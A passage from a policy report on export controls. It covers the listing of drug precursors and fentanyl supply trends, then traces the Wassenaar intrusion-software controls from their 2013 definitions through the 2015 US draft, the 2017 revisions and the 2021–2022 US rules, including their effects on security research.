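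Listing did not end the trade in the listed chemicals either. In 2023, governments seized more than 580 kilograms of one of the two 2017 precursors, although recorded lawful trade in it amounts to about two grams a year. The board suspects that unregistered sellers supply it. Listing does allow the exporting government to notify the importing government of a shipment in advance, and the importing government can object. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, reports that such a notice stopped chemicals that could have produced up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl. These notices catch only sellers who use official channels.

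A second large cut-off may nevertheless have occurred. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States fell from 76,282 in 2023 to 48,422 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (January 2026) uses American and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions to argue that a major supply disruption explains much of the fall and was possibly tied to action by the Chinese government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that mentions of fentanyl shortages rose sharply in mid-2023, when deaths began to fall, and that deaths fell at around the same time in Canada, which has very different drug policies.

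The evidence is weaker than for 1995 because nobody can identify the date when officials cut the supply. China stepped up its efforts after a November 2023 summit with the United States in San Francisco, several months after the first reports of shortages, and it finished listing the internationally controlled fentanyl precursors only in June 2025. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* argues that weaker fentanyl does not prove there was less of it, and suggests that the end of the pandemic may have contributed to the drop in overdoses. The comparison with Canada cannot settle whether it did, since the pandemic ended there too.

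Later shipping data are more consistent with the trade adapting than with a lasting shortage. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), an NSDPI analysis published by the University of Virginia, found that the volume of shipments of drug-related chemicals to Mexico has stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies and kinds of chemical have all changed.

### Listing whole families

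Governments can slow this substitution by listing related chemicals together, so that a small change to a molecule no longer takes it off the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has used this approach from the start. Where an entry describes a group of chemicals with interchangeable parts, every combination counts as listed unless the entry exempts it. The drug convention was extended in a similar way in December 2024 to cover 16 designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, in two series of close relatives. None of the 16 had a known lawful use or regular trade.

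The clearest result of controlling a whole family of chemicals concerns fentanyl itself, not its precursors. In 2016 and 2017, China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments. In 2019 China placed all fentanyl-related substances under control as a class, so sellers could no longer evade the rules by switching to one of the potentially thousands of variants that laboratories can make. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct shipments to the United States then almost stopped. Traffickers instead bought precursors from China and moved the last stage of production to Mexico. The trade had shifted one step back in the supply chain, to chemicals that have more lawful uses and are harder to control.

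Canada has tried to anticipate the next substitute. In 2025 it put three fentanyl precursors under temporary control. Its scientists then concluded that two chemicals closely related to one of the three could replace it. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Schedule VI to the Controlled Drugs and Substances Act* (2026) put all five under permanent control from 12 April 2026, although neither substitute had turned up at the border or in an illegal laboratory.

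The same order estimates the cost to lawful users in unusual detail. Officials expected about 20 new applications for licences or registrations over ten years, and no more than 50,000 Canadian dollars in costs for applications, criminal record checks and reading the rules. Only one lawful import of the three temporarily controlled chemicals had been made since the controls began. Disinfectants and food packaging contain traces of one of the three, but their makers are covered by an exemption for mixtures that contain no more than 30 per cent of it. The estimate leaves out the cost of secure storage, which officials could not calculate. Health Canada sent its survey to firms that already held some kind of licence or certificate, and received 27 replies, so it may have missed users who had never dealt with drug controls.

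The burden of a wider definition therefore depends on how much lawful trade the family contains. The Canadian relatives have few buyers, but acetic anhydride, the main controlled chemical in heroin production, has a very large lawful market. In the year to November 2024, governments sent 2,239 advance notices covering about 800 million litres of it. Importing countries objected to 101 of these shipments, mostly for administrative reasons. Seizures worldwide in 2023 came to 23,695 litres, roughly one litre for every 34,000 in the following year's notified trade. Seizures undercount what traffickers obtain, but even after a large correction, officials would still be reviewing a very large volume of lawful trade for each harmful sale, as in the worst rows of the licences-per-stop formula. Most known diversion of acetic anhydride also now happens inside countries, which export notices do not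 cover.

The International Narcotics Control Board uses a lighter measure for unlisted chemicals, a watch list. Its slides from 2025 describe definitions that extend to common derivatives and other substances that can be converted into a listed precursor. Governments can pass the list to industry and send each other voluntary notices of shipments, and 66 importing governments now receive these notices regularly. Lawful buyers do not need a licence, but suppliers can also ignore the list without breaking any international rule. American officials complained in 2025 that China had in many cases not acted against companies that sold unlisted precursors.

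## The 2013 controls on intrusion software and the problem of definition

When the Wassenaar states added controls on intrusion software to their dual-use list in December 2013, they had to describe the software by its behaviour. A control list can identify a chemical by its registry number, but software has no equivalent because a programmer can rewrite a program without changing what it does.

### Spyware sales and two proposals

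The controls grew out of the Arab uprisings of 2011. When governments fell, their opened archives showed which foreign firms had supplied their security agencies. In *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*, Maurer (2016) testified to the US Helsinki Commission that companies in North America and Europe had sold surveillance technology to countries from Libya to Bahrain, and that existing export rules did not cover some of it.

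Two cases embarrassed the French and British governments. The French company Amesys had supplied an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. The other case involved FinFisher, spyware from Gamma, a firm based in Britain and Germany. It had allegedly infected 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). Britain had reportedly restricted FinFisher in 2012, but only because it used encryption.

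France proposed an entry for systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale, and Britain proposed one for intrusion software. All 41 members accepted both. Maurer notes that this brought human rights into an arrangement whose stated mission is international security and stability. Security was also part of the British case. In slides included in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a British official identified attacks by criminal organisations and states as the concern, and noted that police forces use the same kind of tool lawfully.

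### What counts as intrusion software

The Dutch blog cyberwar.nl (2013) reproduces the text that the members adopted. To count as intrusion software, a program must meet two conditions.

Intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to get past a device's defences. It may avoid "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs, firewalls and systems that detect intruders, or defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques that stop a device from running harmful code. The text's examples of countermeasures are refusing to run code from areas of memory meant for data, placing parts of a program at unpredictable addresses in memory, and sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the system.

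The program must also do at least one of two things: take or change data on the device, or alter the normal course of another program so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes three groups of software:

- debuggers, tools for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine;
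- software that enforces copyright restrictions;
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their own equipment.

The 2013 controls on intrusion software set no numerical thresholds. Anderson points out in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that most other entries for computers rely on performance figures. A seller can measure a valve, but a software developer has to judge what a program was "specially designed" to do.

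### Why the list leaves out the spyware itself

The members defined intrusion software but did not list it. They listed the things around it:

- **Entry 4.A.5** covers systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software.
- **Entry 4.D.4** covers software for the same four purposes.
- **Entry 4.E.1.c** covers "technology", meaning technical data or assistance, for developing intrusion software.

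Related entries extend the control to software and technology for making the listed products.

According to the British slides, the controls have this structure because each copy of intrusion software is different, and because any infected device could be an export violation if the software itself were on the list. A traveller with an infected phone would unknowingly export a controlled item at every border. British officials also told Privacy International that listing the software would hinder researchers who send each other malware samples.

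The structure also fits the way vendors sell spyware. Anderson, a security researcher writing for the digital rights group Access, reviewed the catalogues of FinFisher and the Italian firm Hacking Team. The program installed on a target's phone needs no licence, even though FinFisher charged at least €1,170 for each target. The new entries do cover the central server, the operator's console, the network equipment that inserts spyware into a target's downloads, and the USB sticks that infect a computer by hand.

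Buyers of these platforms need continuing help from the seller. In 2010 Gamma and a partner negotiated a contract with a customer in Oman that included 45 days of paid analysis, installation and training, followed by a year of updates. Anderson therefore expected less resale through third countries than for most controlled goods. A spyware vendor has to know whose network it is connecting to, whereas Khan's network could hide Libya behind a trading company in Dubai.

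The technology entry departs from this approach because it covers the knowledge needed to make the software that the members left off the list. An unpublished design for a program that infects phones may need a licence, even though an infected phone can cross a border without one.

General exemptions to all these entries cover software that anyone can buy at retail and install without substantial help from the supplier, software and technology in the public domain, and basic scientific research. The retail exemption does not cover products that the list controls separately for their encryption.

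### Five programs under the 2013 text

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argue in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the controls cover most of the security field, while Anderson argues that they cover only a small group of surveillance products. The table applies the 2013 wording, which members have since amended, to five kinds of program.

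| Program | Words that could catch it | Words that could exempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware control server | Software to operate or communicate with intrusion software | None, if the vendor sells only to governments and supports the product |
| Penetration-testing kit | Software to generate or deliver intrusion software | Retail sale without substantial support, or publication |
| Self-updating program | Changes data on the device and runs instructions from outside | Nobody designed it to avoid detection or defeat protections |
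| Demonstration that a flaw is real | Technology for developing intrusion software | Intrusion software itself is not listed; publication |
| Debugger | Alters the course of another program | Exclusion by name |

Nobody seriously disputes that the drafters had the spyware control server in mind. Just Security, a law and policy site, accepted that the negotiators meant to cover products like FinFisher but doubted that the wording drew a clear line around them. Code that installs a hidden program is unlisted if it counts as part of that program, but it needs a licence if it counts as a separate tool.

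Penetration-testing kits let security firms attack a client's systems with the client's permission. Such a kit generates and delivers programs that get past defences, so it fits the entry as closely as a spyware server does. Whether it is controlled depends on how the maker distributes it. In the British slides, penetration-testing software is an example of a controlled item, and open-source versions are an example of an uncontrolled one.

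British guidance of August 2015 also exempted mass-market products. It required a licence for other testing tools, even for transfers within an international company, according to Tom Cross, a security executive quoted in iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. Anderson had expected most such tools to count as generally available, but noted that some suppliers may sell only to security professionals to prevent misuse. A supplier that vets its buyers may therefore lose the exemption, while BlackShades, a $40 spyware program, keeps it because anyone can buy a copy. However, attackers linked to governments have used such retail spyware against dissidents.

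Self-updating programs fetch new code from their makers and run it, which meets the second half of the definition. An ordinary updater does not meet the first half, since it has no need to hide. Tools for updating a server that must keep running are harder to classify, because they have to find code that the operating system deliberately placed at an unpredictable address. Bratus and colleagues think a reasonable judge could call this defeating a protection.

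The list also exempts the minimum code needed to maintain products whose export a government has authorised. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, find it unclear whether this exemption covers updates that are not compiled code. FinFisher sold a tool that disguised spyware as a software update. The control covers that tool because its makers designed it to deliver spyware, but legitimate updaters use the same technique.

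Demonstrations of software flaws caused the most disagreement. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it with an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and has it do something harmless such as opening the calculator. If the exploit has to escape a sandbox to do this, it meets the definition of intrusion software. The exploit itself is still not a listed item, but the unpublished knowledge behind it may count as "technology" for developing intrusion software. Publishing that knowledge would remove the problem, but researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker first, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

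Experts read this part of the text in opposite ways:

- Granick, in *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*, concluded a month after the 2013 meeting that the changes put exploits under control, including "zero-days", which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.
- Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, took the same view. It announced that it would restrict its business, according to the Internet Governance Project.
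- British officials told Privacy International that zero-days were not controlled, because a mere potential to serve intrusion software was not enough.
- Anderson agreed with the officials. An exploit helps some spyware past a device's protections, but it neither runs the spyware platform nor serves as the delivery system.

The British guidance of 2015 left it unclear what the controls covered. Under that guidance, an explanation of how to defeat a security protection and run externally supplied instructions would probably not be controlled if the only result it described was launching a calculator program. Cross objected that launching the calculator is running externally supplied instructions, and that no clear line separates such a demonstration from malicious code.

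The disagreement persists. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) reports that some governments now consider that the entries cover flaws and exploits. One official interviewed for the guide made an exception for reporting flaws for repair, which explanatory notes added in 2017 also protect. Companies remain unsure whether the entries cover exploits that they write to test a client's defences when no such report will follow. The British notice is still the only national guidance devoted to these entries.

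Debuggers let a programmer pause a running program, inspect it and change what it does next. The controls exclude debuggers by name, which protects the complete product but perhaps not its parts. Bratus and colleagues observe that the component that interrupts the other program, without its graphical display, might not look like a debugger to a judge.

The exclusions do not name fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to find what makes it fail. Anderson groups them with debuggers, and British officials said fuzzers needed no licence. Bratus and colleagues consider them controlled, because a fuzzer automates a crucial step in developing intrusion software. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, Privacy International could not establish why the negotiators had named debuggers but not security research products.

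### The case against the definition

Bratus and colleagues argue that these difficulties all arise because the definition wrongly treats a technique as though it had only one use. Antivirus products, remote-management tools and operating systems all alter the course of other programs. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself this way and protected many users before Microsoft offered a solution. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts the functions of a running program, and both developers who repair software and malware writers use it. The phrase "standard execution path" is also doubtful, since Firefox users could choose among more than ten thousand add-ons that change how the browser runs.

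On this view, a longer list of exclusions would not help, because the exclusions name finished products while the definition describes operations that all kinds of products combine. The list would also omit harmless combinations that engineers have not yet invented.

Bratus and colleagues also object to the controls on the surrounding tools. These controls assume a clear boundary between a program and the tools that produce it, but programmers keep moving work across that boundary. Code they once wrote by hand goes into shared libraries, and later a tool generates it.

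A large program contains far more bugs than its maker can investigate, and many of them are harmless. Security researchers therefore build tools that generate exploits automatically, to prove which bugs are dangerous and should be repaired first. Under the 2013 text, two researchers could exchange a sample of malware without a licence but might need one to exchange the tool that found the weakness it exploits. According to Bratus and colleagues, effective cooperation now depends on sharing such tools.

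### The narrow reading

Anderson's reply rests mainly on the words "specially designed". Under the American test for that phrase, which Anderson cites, a general-purpose library that malware authors also use would not qualify. Privacy International talked to people who had negotiated the text and likewise reported that a product would not be controlled merely because an attacker might find it useful.

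The exemption for published material covers much of the rest. Metasploit, a widely used open-source testing kit, falls outside the control, as does the software people use to unlock their own phones. Anderson also points out that the technology entry covers only the development of intrusion software, while most such entries also cover production and use.

The narrow reading has three weak points. Most countries have no legal definition of "specially designed", as Privacy International acknowledged, so national authorities may interpret it differently. The text also says "specially designed *or modified*", so a general tool that somebody adapts for an attack may qualify whatever its original purpose. Finally, publication does little to protect a security firm's private research, or a flaw that its discoverer is keeping secret until the maker has repaired it.

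Later official statements support Anderson on some points and Bratus and colleagues on others. The British slides exempt malware samples and "bug bounty" reports, for which companies pay people who find flaws in their products. But they list commercial penetration-testing software as controlled, and some governments also control exploits. Anderson wrote his paper partly to advise officials on how they should apply the text, and he conceded that researchers, who have little access to export lawyers, might abandon lawful work because they were unsure what the controls covered. When the United States proposed a much broader reading in 2015, researchers and companies objected so strongly that it withdrew the proposal.

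### Technique and purpose

A penetration tester and a spy can run the same program on the same computer. The owner has agreed to the tester's work, but an official cannot discover this by examining the program's code. The threshold for frequency changers works because a centrifuge needs a frequency that a lift does not. No similar technical difference separates an attack on a computer from a test of its defences, because a good test has to imitate an attack.

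The drafters in effect used stealth as a substitute for lack of consent. Only the definition's exclusion for tracking software depends on who installs a program. The substitute works for many products, since people who install tracking software on their own laptops have little reason to hide it from their antivirus program. But a penetration tester may also need to hide, because the client wants to know whether its monitoring would notice an intruder.

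Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. This definition would cover spyware that copies a dissident's messages to a ministry, but not most debuggers, updaters and demonstrations of flaws, which do not need to send anyone's data away in secret.

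This definition fits the human rights purpose of the control better than its security purpose. It would miss software that sabotages a machine without sending data anywhere, although the British slides listed cyber attacks as a concern. Bratus and colleagues also wanted to control surveillance software directly, which would bring back the problem of the traveller with an infected phone.

Anderson would keep the definition as it is and have officials judge each product's purpose from its circumstances. Officials would ask whether the vendor sells only to police and intelligence agencies, whether it works with spyware firms, and whether the product could do its job if the user knew about it. They could easily identify FinFisher and Hacking Team this way, since none of those firms' products had any conceivable use in strengthening security. However, officials can ask these questions only after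 an exporter has approached them or an investigation has begun. Before that, researchers have to decide alone whether they need a licence. The European Union later added a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance products that may be used for repression, but Bromley and Brockmann know of no report that any member state has applied it.

The French entry on internet monitoring shows that a definition based on function can be narrow. It covers only systems that operate on a network of national scale and extract and index the content of messages, search it by personal details such as names, and map a person's relationships. American officials expected it to cover five or six products. Few lawful network tools do all of this, so the entry caused little alarm. But it misses most of the equipment whose sale to repressive governments had caused controversy. Anderson examined a monitoring system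 that an Italian company had contracted to supply to Syria and found that the component most likely to need a licence was the one that mapped relationships. A seller that left out this component might have needed no licence for the rest.

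## Harm to security research and the revisions of 2015 to 2022

Most other Wassenaar members adopted the 2013 entries on intrusion software before the United States did. On 20 May 2015 BIS published a draft American version and gave the public two months to comment. The reaction was so hostile that BIS dropped the draft, and American diplomats asked the other members to change the Wassenaar text. No American rule took effect until March 2022.

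### The American proposal

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the draft rule published by BIS, would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The items included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weak points, and unpublished knowledge for developing intrusion software. BIS took the latter to cover "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", which describes much of a security firm's daily work. Under the deemed export rule, firms would also have needed a licence to share this knowledge with foreign colleagues in the same office.

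BIS also withheld nearly all licence exceptions, leaving little beyond the one for exports to the American government or on its behalf. Retail software and many goods bound for close allies can normally be exported from the United States without a licence, but the draft did not extend either exception to these items. It ruled out the exception for encryption products too, although BIS believed that encryption controls already covered most of the items. BIS expected to compensate by issuing broad licences for certain kinds of buyer and destination, but the draft did not set out their terms.

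Officials would have looked favourably on exports to American subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, to contractual partners of American companies in allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have judged other applications case by case, with human rights among the considerations. But they would have presumed that they should deny a licence for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine. The presumption made sense for an arms dealer's stock of secret software flaws, but it would also have applied to defenders, who are most useful when they find a flaw before anyone else does.

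Applicants would have had to describe the security functions of their software, identify the parts that came from other firms, and explain how they had kept rootkit and zero-day functions out. BIS could also have demanded the relevant source code. It estimated that the paperwork would take 58 minutes per application, but acknowledged that it did not know the rule's overall impact and asked commenters whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

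Most of this strictness was BIS's own choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015), an American civil liberties group, pointed out that Wassenaar did not require such controls and that Britain had implemented the same text without restricting exploits, fuzzers or the reporting of flaws.

### What the commenters predicted

BIS received almost 300 comments, according to its later account in the Federal Register (2022). The Benton Institute's *Wassenaar*, a notice of a congressional hearing, gives the number as 264 and describes the comments as overwhelmingly opposed. Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad* reports that they came from legislators, companies and campaign groups.

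The most concrete forecast came from Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security manager at Google, who wrote that the company would have to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Google's engineers in many countries discuss flaws by email, in bug-tracking systems, in chat and in person, and any of these exchanges might have counted as an export. BIS had stated in its published answers to common questions that information about a flaw and its causes would not be controlled, but Google's lawyers believed that it sometimes would be. Google asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer, and for freedom to share information with its own engineers in any country.

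Security companies objected to the Wassenaar definition as well as to the American draft. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that Symantec, FireEye and other vendors said the definition covered their own protective products, which hook into a system and modify its code to guard it. They also worried about its effect on proof-of-concept exploits and tools that find flaws automatically.

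Human rights groups wanted the control to survive in a narrower form. Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, a joint submission with Access, Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups, argued that BIS could reach the spyware trade without harming research. The groups proposed three main changes:

- BIS would restore the exception for retail software.
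- It would issue broad licences for penetration-testing products that went to users outside government.
- It would apply the control on technology only to transfers to governments, or for military or police purposes.

Privacy International (2018) likewise wanted licences only for well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit protection for research.

Google held that only the Wassenaar members could fix the scope of the controls, at their annual meeting, while these human rights groups thought a carefully written American rule would be enough.

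The most specific prediction of harm came after BIS had withdrawn the draft. In January 2016 Iain Mulholland of VMware, which makes software for running virtual computers, told two House subcommittees that over half of the flaws that outsiders had reported to VMware in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries. HSToday quotes him as saying that in most cases the sender would have needed an export licence. Mulholland was warning that flaws would go unreported, but many of those countries had already adopted the 2013 entries, and the reports had still arrived. The senders either did not know about the rules, believed the rules did not apply, or had obtained licences. The figure therefore indicates how many exchanges a strict reading of the rules would cover, but not how many the rules stopped.

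### Two documented cases

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers break into phones, browsers and other products in front of an audience. Its sponsor, Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative, bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the products' makers. Before the March 2015 contest in Vancouver, the organisers warned entrants that exploits were export-controlled and advised them to consult lawyers, according to Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015).

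HP then withdrew from the mobile edition, due to take place in Japan that November. SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement* quotes HP's statement, which blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in Wassenaar countries. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost, a security news site, that during the contest each flaw had to pass from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer within minutes, perhaps across two borders. Nobody could get a licence that fast, and HP found no clear way to avoid needing one. The company reportedly spent about a million dollars on legal advice. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference, said that the sum was "not a joke", but Timpe would not confirm it.

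In the summer of 2015, HP decided to stop sponsoring the contest in Japan because it was worried about Japan's rules, not the American draft. Timpe and Ruiu both found Canada's version of the same Wassenaar text much clearer, and HP still planned to take part in Vancouver the following spring. Ruiu kept the Japanese contest going and looked for other sponsors. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (Ruiu 2015), a message to a security mailing list, he called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

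The other case concerns Grant Willcox, an ethical hacking student at Northumbria University in England. He studied EMET, a free Microsoft tool that makes it harder for attackers to exploit flaws in other programs, and wrote three exploits to get past it. One of them defeated all of EMET's protections on a fully patched computer. He left the exploits out of the dissertation he published in 2015. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes his explanation that he could not release them publicly, or even to researchers outside the UK, without an export licence.

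Export rules were only part of the reason. The university's ethics board had refused public release because somebody might use the exploits to attack a company. Publishing them would have taken them outside the export controls, which exempt published material. The Wassenaar rules did affect the compromise that Willcox then considered, sharing the code privately with responsible researchers, because he believed he could do so only within Britain. Threatpost reports that he asked the British customs authority for advice, and it referred him to another department without clarifying his case. Willcox also said that the university might have reached the same decision if it had had time to read the guidance that BIS later published.

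British officials did not regard such exploits as controlled, so Willcox may have withheld his code from foreign colleagues because of a rule that did not cover it. HP, which could afford expensive lawyers, also had trouble working out what the rules required. Both cases are better evidence of harm from unclear rules than from refusals, since neither party appears to have applied for a licence.

The evidence for a wider chilling effect is weak. Ruiu detested the controls and had every reason to collect examples of the harm they did, yet in September 2015 he knew of no earlier case of harm to research that he considered genuine. Threatpost called Willcox's work one of the few publicly reported cases. Quieter effects would go unreported, because a researcher who decides not to email a foreign colleague has nothing to announce. Detecting them would require comparing the number of flaws researchers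 reported across borders before and after each country adopted the entries. VMware's figure can't provide that comparison because it covers only one company in one year.

### The encryption precedent

Many of the people who objected in 2015 remembered an earlier dispute over encryption. In the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, companies could freely export only weakened versions of their products, typically with 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a modest group of computers to try them all.

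Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued over the controls, arguing that they violated his right to publish source code. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held, in Junger's case, that the American constitution protects source code as speech. That January the government had already let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, and had lifted most controls on published source code.

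Many web servers continued to accept the weak keys after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper forces a connection to use the old export-grade keys. When FREAK was disclosed, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted such keys. Logjam affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites.

The precedent of the encryption rules only partly supports the critics of 2015. Those rules led companies to weaken widely used products. The controls on intrusion software did not require this, but they risked delaying the repair of flaws that could not be reported without a licence.

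### Renegotiation in 2016 and 2017

BIS withdrew the draft and went back to the other government departments involved, according to the House Oversight Committee. It concluded that the Wassenaar text needed to change, and did not write the narrower American rule that human rights groups had urged. At the January 2016 hearing Ann Ganzer, the State Department official responsible for conventional arms threat reduction, said that knowing what they knew by then, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). In March the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls altogether.

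The American delegation took technical experts from the security industry to the negotiations, but at the December 2016 meeting it could not persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language. Because Wassenaar works by consensus, the United States needed every member's agreement to change a text it had accepted three years earlier. Groups of legislators from both parties then pressed the new administration to try again.

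In December 2017 the members agreed on three substantial changes and a clarification:

- **Controlled tools.** The 2013 entries covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The new wording is "generation, command and control, or delivery".
- **Technology.** The control on knowledge no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
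- **Updates.** The software entry no longer covers programs that only provide updates or upgrades. The update must operate with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into a listed item or into intrusion software.
- **Checks.** Governments keep the right to verify that people who rely on the exemptions for disclosure and incident response really qualify.

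The first change removes a wide category of tools from the list. A malware analyst's tool may communicate with a hostile program to study it, and the 2013 text, read literally, could have covered that tool. "Command and control" is the security industry's term for the system from which an attacker directs infected machines, so it describes the spyware operator's console much more closely than the 2013 wording did.

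The exemption for disclosure applies only if the recipient is responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair and the purpose of the exchange is to resolve the flaw. BIS later copied both conditions into American law. The exemption for incident response works the same way for information about an attack. Both exemptions cover technology, meaning knowledge, but not the tools that the other entries list.

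Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure who had advised the American delegation, welcomed the result. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) also welcomed it, since its author had worried more about obstacles to reporting flaws and sharing the tools that control networks of infected computers than about the most common objections. Hinck was more cautious because the members had not changed the definition of intrusion software, so a protective product that met it before December 2017 still met it afterwards.

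### The American rules of 2021 and 2022

BIS took almost four years to turn the new text into American law. It published an interim rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), in the Federal Register on 21 October 2021. The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, but the agency postponed it to 7 March to prepare more guidance. BIS issued the final version on 26 May 2022.

The rule reverses the structure of the 2015 draft. Under that draft, nearly every export needed a licence. Now a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets exporters send the same kinds of item to most countries without applying. The limits depend on who receives the item:

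| Recipient | Does ACE apply to intrusion software items? |
|---|---|
| Companies, individuals and governments in most countries | Yes |
| Private recipients in countries that raise national security concerns or are under an arms embargo | Only for disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is an American subsidiary, bank, insurer or civil medical institution |
| Government bodies in countries on a longer list of concern | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
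| Anyone in the countries under the strictest American controls | No |

Nearly 40 countries have special limits, including China, Venezuela and Vietnam, according to Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022). Sharing with a foreign colleague inside the United States is mostly unrestricted, even if the colleague comes from one of these countries, unless the colleague is acting for that country's government. This freedom does not extend to nationals of the countries in the last row.

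ACE also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or computer systems without the owner's authorisation. The 2013 definition, which BIS left unchanged, uses stealth as a proxy for lack of consent. This end-use condition tests for consent directly, and the exporter can at least ask the customer about it. A vendor selling attack tools to a client with permission to test a network can meet the condition, but a vendor who knows that the customer will spy on journalists cannot.

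The rule does not control exploits themselves. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that even a program that both attacks a device and controls other attacking programs counts as intrusion software, and so is not listed in this category. Military exploits may still fall under the separate controls on munitions.

Penetration testers also got guidance on when they need an export licence. A tester who runs software from a server in the United States to test a foreign client is not exporting it. A tester who carries the software abroad on a laptop can usually rely on an exception for tools of the trade. Installing it on the client's network may require a licence.

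Many commercial testing products contain encryption, and these stay under the older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. BIS noticed that a seller could therefore avoid ACE's end-use condition by adding encryption to a listed tool. To prevent this, the final rule adds the same condition to the encryption exception for the relevant tools.

BIS expected the new controls to produce 170 extra licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and 30 dollars an hour, they would cost exporters 2,520 dollars in total. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but supplied no figures. The estimate combines two parts:

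- For entries that already existed, BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020, of which 120 went to countries where ACE is restricted.
- For the new entries it had no data. It worked from the value of American exports of computing and telecommunications services, and assumed that ACE would cover about 1,010 shipments a year and that 50 would need a licence.

On these figures, 170 of 2,040 shipments, or about 8 per cent, would need a licence, so the exception removes most of the reviews. But an email about a flaw has no customs value and does not appear in shipment data, so the estimate leaves out the kind of exchange that worried Google. It also leaves out the time researchers spend working out whether the rule applies.

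### One disclosure under four texts

Suppose a researcher finds an undisclosed flaw in a mail program. She writes an exploit that gets past the computer's protections and opens the calculator, and adds unpublished notes on how she built it. She sends the code and notes to the program's maker in Germany, and later to a Chinese ministry that uses the program. For the two Wassenaar texts, she works in a country that has copied them into its law, and for the two American texts, she works in the United States.

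| Text | Are the notes controlled when she sends them to the German maker? | And to the Chinese ministry? |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, 2013 | Probably | Probably |
| American draft, 2015 | Probably | Probably |
| Wassenaar, December 2017 | No | Not if the ministry's recipients are responsible for the repair |
| American rules, 2021–2022 | No | Same condition, but any listed tool needs a licence |

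The result depends on the notes because the exploit itself is not a listed item, at least on the reading that British officials and later BIS adopted. Under the 2013 text, the notes are technology for developing intrusion software, whatever her reason for sending them. A licensing office might well approve the German transfer and refuse the Chinese one, but the German maker could not start a repair until the office had decided.

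The 2015 draft would have made the German case harder. The maker would not have counted as a favoured commercial partner, since that status required a contract with an American company. Her application would have gone to case-by-case review, where the presumption against zero-day capabilities might have applied because nobody had yet repaired the flaw. BIS suggested in its published answers that much of her information would not be controlled. Google did not trust that reading even with a team of lawyers, and a lone researcher would have had less reason to trust it.

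The German case has been simple since December 2017, because the researcher is writing so that the maker, which is responsible for the repair, can carry it out. BIS confirmed in its 2022 answers that a researcher may privately disclose an exploit, and the information explaining it, to a foreign vendor without authorisation.

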